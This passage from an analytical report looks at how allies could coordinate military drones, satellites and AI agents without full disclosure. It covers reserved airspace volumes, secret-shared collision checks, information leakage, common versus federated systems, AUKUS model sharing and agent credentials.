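| | Eastbound drone | Northbound drone | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance east | 0 to 1,000 m | 480 to 580 m | 480 to 580 m |
| Distance north | 450 to 550 m | 0 to 1,000 m | 450 to 550 m |
| Height | 60 to 90 m | 80 to 110 m | 80 to 90 m |
| Time | 10:00 to 10:02 | 10:01 to 10:03 | 10:01 to 10:02 |

The volumes conflict because they overlap in all four rows. Removing the overlap in any one row resolves the conflict, so the northbound operator can raise its volume by 10 metres or delay it by a minute. Neither operator learns the purpose of the other's flight.

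The operators could also resolve the conflict without changing either flight, by reserving smaller volumes. Both drones fly at 10 metres a second. The eastbound drone crosses the shared square between 48 and 58 seconds after 10:00, and the northbound drone between 45 and 55 seconds after 10:01. If each may be up to 15 seconds early or late, they need the square at these times:

Eastbound: 10:00:33 to 10:01:13

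Northbound: 10:01:30 to 10:02:10

The reserved volumes no longer overlap. Smaller volumes waste less airspace but reveal more precisely where each drone will be. An ally can therefore disclose less by reserving larger volumes, but this leaves less airspace for everyone else. A drone searching for a target has less choice, because it cannot know its route in advance and would have to reserve a large area.

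An airspace reservation would not have to name its owner. If the controllers of the American Reaper had reserved its airspace in a coalition system in 2024, the crew of the frigate Hessen would have had a reason to hold fire without learning whose drone it was or what it was doing. But the reservation would also have protected any Houthi drone in the same airspace, so the crew would still have needed a way to tell the two apart.

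Volumes protect a drone only while it stays inside them. Wind, a navigation fault or jamming can take it outside, and then the other two layers have to work. According to *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026), these layers are less well prepared. Current plans for drone traffic management do not define an air-to-air radio channel or message format for keeping drones separated in flight, rules for how old a message may be, or a way to authenticate the sender. Existing broadcasts such as Remote ID identify a drone but do not include what it will do in the next few seconds. NATO's track messages also omit this information.

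Standards bodies and the drone industry support this approach. In *Global Standards, Open Source, Risk and the Forging the New Digital Airspace*, Kenul (2025) reports broad support for open-source software and harmonised standards at three industry meetings in Zurich and Lisbon. He represents a trade publication on standards matters, and support at such meetings does not show how many collisions the exchange of volumes prevents. Civil operators also have an incentive to keep the system working, whereas an enemy would try to flood it with false reservations.

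### Checking for collisions without revealing orbits

The problem for satellite operators is closer to that of the British and French submarines, because they want to avoid collisions without revealing exactly where their satellites will be. Suh, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis*, explain that precise orbits could help an enemy aim an anti-satellite weapon, or show a competitor how long a satellite is likely to keep working. Operators therefore often rely on tracking from outside, which does not include the other side's planned manoeuvres. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite and a working American one collided, leaving more than 1,800 pieces of debris larger than 10 centimetres.

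Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from private data while revealing only the result. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) explains a common form, additive secret sharing, in which each party splits its number into random-looking shares and sends them to separate servers. The example below applies the method to two allied drones on a 100-kilometre route, one at kilometre 62 and the other at kilometre 57. The arithmetic wraps round at 100, so 162 counts as 62.

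| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ally's shares | 17 | 80 | 65 | 162, or 62 |
| Second ally's shares | 41 | 29 | 87 | 157, or 57 |
| First minus second | 76 | 51 | 78 | 205, or 5 |

Each ally picks two of its three shares at random and chooses the third so that they add up to its position. Each server sees only its own column, which holds one share from each ally and reveals nothing about either position. It subtracts one share from the other and passes on the difference. The three differences add up to 5 kilometres, and no server receives either position (62 or 57).

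This answer still reveals too much, since the first ally knows its own drone is at kilometre 62 and can work out that the other is 5 kilometres behind. To protect the positions, the servers would have to keep the difference split into shares too and reveal only whether it is below a safe limit. That is slower because, although each server can add and subtract on its own, the servers must exchange messages to multiply or compare secret numbers, and waiting for those messages takes most of the time.

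The satellite calculation needs much more than a subtraction. Each operator privately enters its satellite's position, velocity, radius and the uncertainty of its position, according to *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017). Let r be the two satellites' radii added together, and σ₁ and σ₂ the combined uncertainty in two directions at right angles to their relative motion. If their predicted paths meet exactly and r is much smaller than both uncertainties, then

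collision probability ≈ r² / (2 × σ₁ × σ₂)

With r = 5 metres and uncertainties of 50 and 25 metres, the probability is 25 / 2,500, or 1 per cent. If the predicted paths miss each other by d metres in the first direction, this result is multiplied by exp(−d² / 2σ₁²). A miss of 100 metres reduces the probability to 0.14 per cent. Exact methods add up many such values, and exponentials are hard to compute on hidden numbers.

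Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, credit a 2014 RAND report with proposing secure computation for calculating these probabilities. The 2016 protocol runs directly between two operators. ShareSat, a project of the Estonian company Cybernetica with funding from the European Space Agency, instead uses three servers that must not collude.

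Lage, Hörmann and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data*, tried homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation was quick when they prepared encrypted tables of values beforehand, but they assumed, without demonstrating, that the system could find the right table. Without tables, computing one of the at least 143 values needed for a complete calculation took at least six minutes, and the fastest attempt was wrong by more than 50 per cent.

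| Work | What it timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hemenway and colleagues | A full check between two operators on a laptop | A few minutes |
| Lage and colleagues | A full check with encrypted tables prepared beforehand | 0.16 to 0.24 seconds |
| Lage and colleagues | One value of the function, without tables | 6 to 41 minutes |
| Varkel, on ShareSat | A full check of one close approach | About 7 minutes |

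More accurate position estimates take longer. ShareSat typically receives satellite positions a minute apart and has to estimate those in between. Varkel found that drawing a straight line between two known points put a satellite about 15 kilometres from its true position. A curve through six points reduced the average error to 3 centimetres, but each estimate took nine times as long.

A seven-minute check is acceptable for satellites, whose operators receive routine collision warnings three times a day, but far too slow for a missile crew with one minute to decide. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 21 kilometres in seven minutes. Simpler checks, such as whether two positions are within a set distance, need fewer steps and should run much faster. Allies could also check planned routes before a mission. For instance, the British and French navies could have compared patrol areas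 on land before either submarine sailed.

Progress towards operational use has been slow. *Decade of Advancement* (Valdma and Veskus, 2025) traces ShareSat to a prototype that Cybernetica published in 2015. By October 2025, Cybernetica had validated the system only in a laboratory and was still looking for a collision-avoidance service to adopt it (Cybernetica, 2025).

### What a yes-or-no answer reveals

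Secure computation hides the inputs, but its output still contains information about them. ShareSat gives the names of the two satellites, the collision probability and the time of closest approach. An operator who also knows the uncertainties can use the probability to narrow down the other satellite's predicted position. In the example above, a result of 0.14 per cent places that position on an ellipse 200 metres long and 100 metres wide around the operator's own, at a known time. This reveals precise information about an orbit that its owner wanted to keep secret, although the owner also needs the warning.

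A plain "yes" or "no" reveals less, but a partner that asks repeatedly can still locate an allied drone. Suppose the drone is hidden somewhere in a square of 100 by 100 kilometres. If the partner may choose any volume, it can ask whether the drone is in the western half, then the northern half of what remains, and so on. Each answer, whether "yes" or "no", halves the search area. The square contains a million smaller squares of 100 by 100 metres, so twenty answers are enough to find the right one (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), provided the drone stays there.

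Allies could reduce this leak by limiting the number of questions and by letting a country ask only about volumes it has committed to use. A navy that had to keep its submarine in whatever volume it asked about could not search the whole ocean. Most answers would be "no" and reveal little. A "yes" would reveal roughly where the other boat would be, but without it the two boats might collide.

Dishonest partners are a harder problem. Suh and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol, even if they try to learn more from the messages they receive. Hemenway and colleagues add authentication codes that can enforce honest calculation, but neither approach can prove that the positions entered are true. If an ally entered a false route to hide a secret flight, both the ally and a partner whose drone was about to collide with that flight would be told there was no conflict, even though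 the calculation was correct.

### One common system or national systems with open interfaces

Allies would avoid many mismatches if they all used the same software. In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for use in its operational headquarters. Staff who share a system can see the same tracks with the same labels if their governments release the data to it. A common system still needs rules for releasing data, and it makes its users depend on the supplier.

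European governments are increasingly concerned about that dependence. The German Marshall Fund (2026) reports that many are reconsidering defence technology cooperation with Washington because American foreign policy has become volatile. They also increasingly see control over data and digital infrastructure as part of sovereignty. NYU DRI's *The Architecture of Trust* warns that foreign-owned systems can give their owners opportunities for surveillance, political pressure or disruption in a crisis. But it also warns that separate national systems can duplicate costs and weaken allied suppliers.

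A shared system can also spread one fault to every user. Suppose four allies each use software that misidentifies a vehicle in 1 per cent of encounters.

| | At least one ally is wrong | All four are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One common program | 1% | 1% |
| Four programs with independent errors | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

Allies with separate programs disagree more often, but at least one of them is almost always right. Allies with a common program agree even when they are all wrong, as the linked Patriot batteries near Karbala did. The difference is smaller in practice, because separate programs trained on similar pictures will make some of the same mistakes. An enemy who finds a flaw in a common program can also exploit it against every ally at once.

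The main alternative to full disclosure is open interfaces, where each country keeps its own systems and agrees on the points where they connect. Gonzales and Harting (2014), in *Designing Unmanned Systems with Greater Autonomy*, proposed a partly open design for drones that would let users insert new autonomy modules. In February 2026 the US Air Force publicly validated its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of common interfaces, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026). But an architecture helps only those who adopt it. *Interoperability for Autonomy* (2024) compared four autonomy architectures across 29 components and concluded that developers needed to unify them.

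Supporters of open interfaces disagree about how much to standardise. Yamada and Schaefer want the Pentagon to standardise a single layer, the messages and tasks that autonomous systems exchange, and leave companies free to compete above and below it. They compare this to the USB port, which let computers connect to devices from many makers. In *Integrated by Mission—Federated for Execution*, a paper from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Seraphin argues that setting standards from the top down could take decades to connect a single chain from sensor to weapon. Seraphin prefers to start with a specific mission, work out what the available systems must exchange for it, and write software to translate between them.

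Translation is quicker to start but harder to extend. Ten systems need up to 45 two-way translators if each pair has its own, but ten if each system translates to a common format. The Hudson paper also suggests evaluating systems individually, including in virtual settings, before the whole group is ready. This would save time, and individual tests can show that a system works and sends valid messages. But they would miss clashes in behaviour, like those between the Hanabi agents, that appear only when systems operate together.

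### The AUKUS exchange of AI models

AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has tried sharing the AI models themselves. More than 70 people took part in a trial in Britain in April 2023, according to Seapower's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*. Teams from the three countries jointly developed machine-learning models to recognise military vehicles, including tanks and other armoured ones, and flew the models on British and Australian drones. The teams updated the models with new targets and passed them between countries. They also retrained models while the drones were in flight, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023).

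Britain's defence laboratory announced a later demonstration in August 2024, in which several drones from each of the three countries flew in the same airspace while a joint team retrained and installed AI on them. The UK government described the exchange of data and control between the countries' technologies as seamless. According to Janes, the laboratory reported significant improvements since 2023. These are the participants' assessments of their own trials, but the trials show that the three governments were willing to release working models to each other.

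Another AUKUS trial tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working if an enemy interfered. Australian scientists attacked unarmed British and American ground vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and navigation interference, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024).

Forces News quotes the British ministry's argument for the trials, which is that sharing AI and the data behind it gives all three countries the best models, avoids duplicated work and ensures interoperability. The claim about interoperability goes too far, because a shared recognition model does not decide which drone turns aside or which one attacks. It does make drones more likely to give a vehicle the same label, which would have helped the two munitions. The three countries also developed the models together, so the trials are not evidence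 that separately built AI can cooperate.

Sharing models discloses more than the other proposals, because a partner that has a model can test it for weaknesses without limit. Three close allies may accept this, but probably not all 32 members of NATO would. Retraining in flight could also cause labels to diverge. If one drone receives an update and another misses it because of jamming, their labels may begin to differ, as the driving decisions of two copies of GPT-3.5 did after separate training. Each label would therefore need a model version attached, just as positions need a time stamp.

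### Verifiable identities for AI agents

Companies face a civilian version of the identification friend or foe (IFF) problem when their AI agents deal with agents from other developers. One possible answer is to give each agent a credential, a digitally signed statement of who built it and whom it acts for. When two agents meet, one sends a fresh random number and the other signs it with a private key that matches the credential. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, so an impostor who steals the checking equipment still cannot pass as a friend, whereas one who captures an IFF set can. If a private key is stolen, someone still has to cancel the credential and notify other agents. The credential also reveals whom the agent works for, which a company may want to keep private. It does not show that the agent will behave safely or follow the same conventions, and an agent without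 one may just come from a developer outside the scheme.

### What each proposal supplies

No single proposal supplies every part of common state while keeping national systems separate, so allies would have to combine several.

| Proposal | Identity | Position | Intention | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural standards | No | No | What a system will do in situations the standard covers | How systems act near each other |
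| Authority profiles and a common halt procedure | No | No | No | When a system may attack, and how to stop it |
| Joint testing and simulation | Where systems' labels differ | No | How systems tend to behave | Whether systems follow the rules |
| Planned volumes | Optional | Within a reserved block of space and time | The planned route | No |
| Secure computation | Only if the answer includes it | Whether two systems will come too close | Only the effect of planned routes on the answer | No |
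| One common system | Shared labels | Shared tracks | Plans that users enter | Rules that users enter |
| Open interfaces | If a system sends it | If a system sends it | If a system sends it | If a system sends it |
| Shared AI models | The same method of recognising vehicles | No | No | No |
| Agent credentials | Who built the agent and whom it serves | No | No | Only permissions written in the credential |
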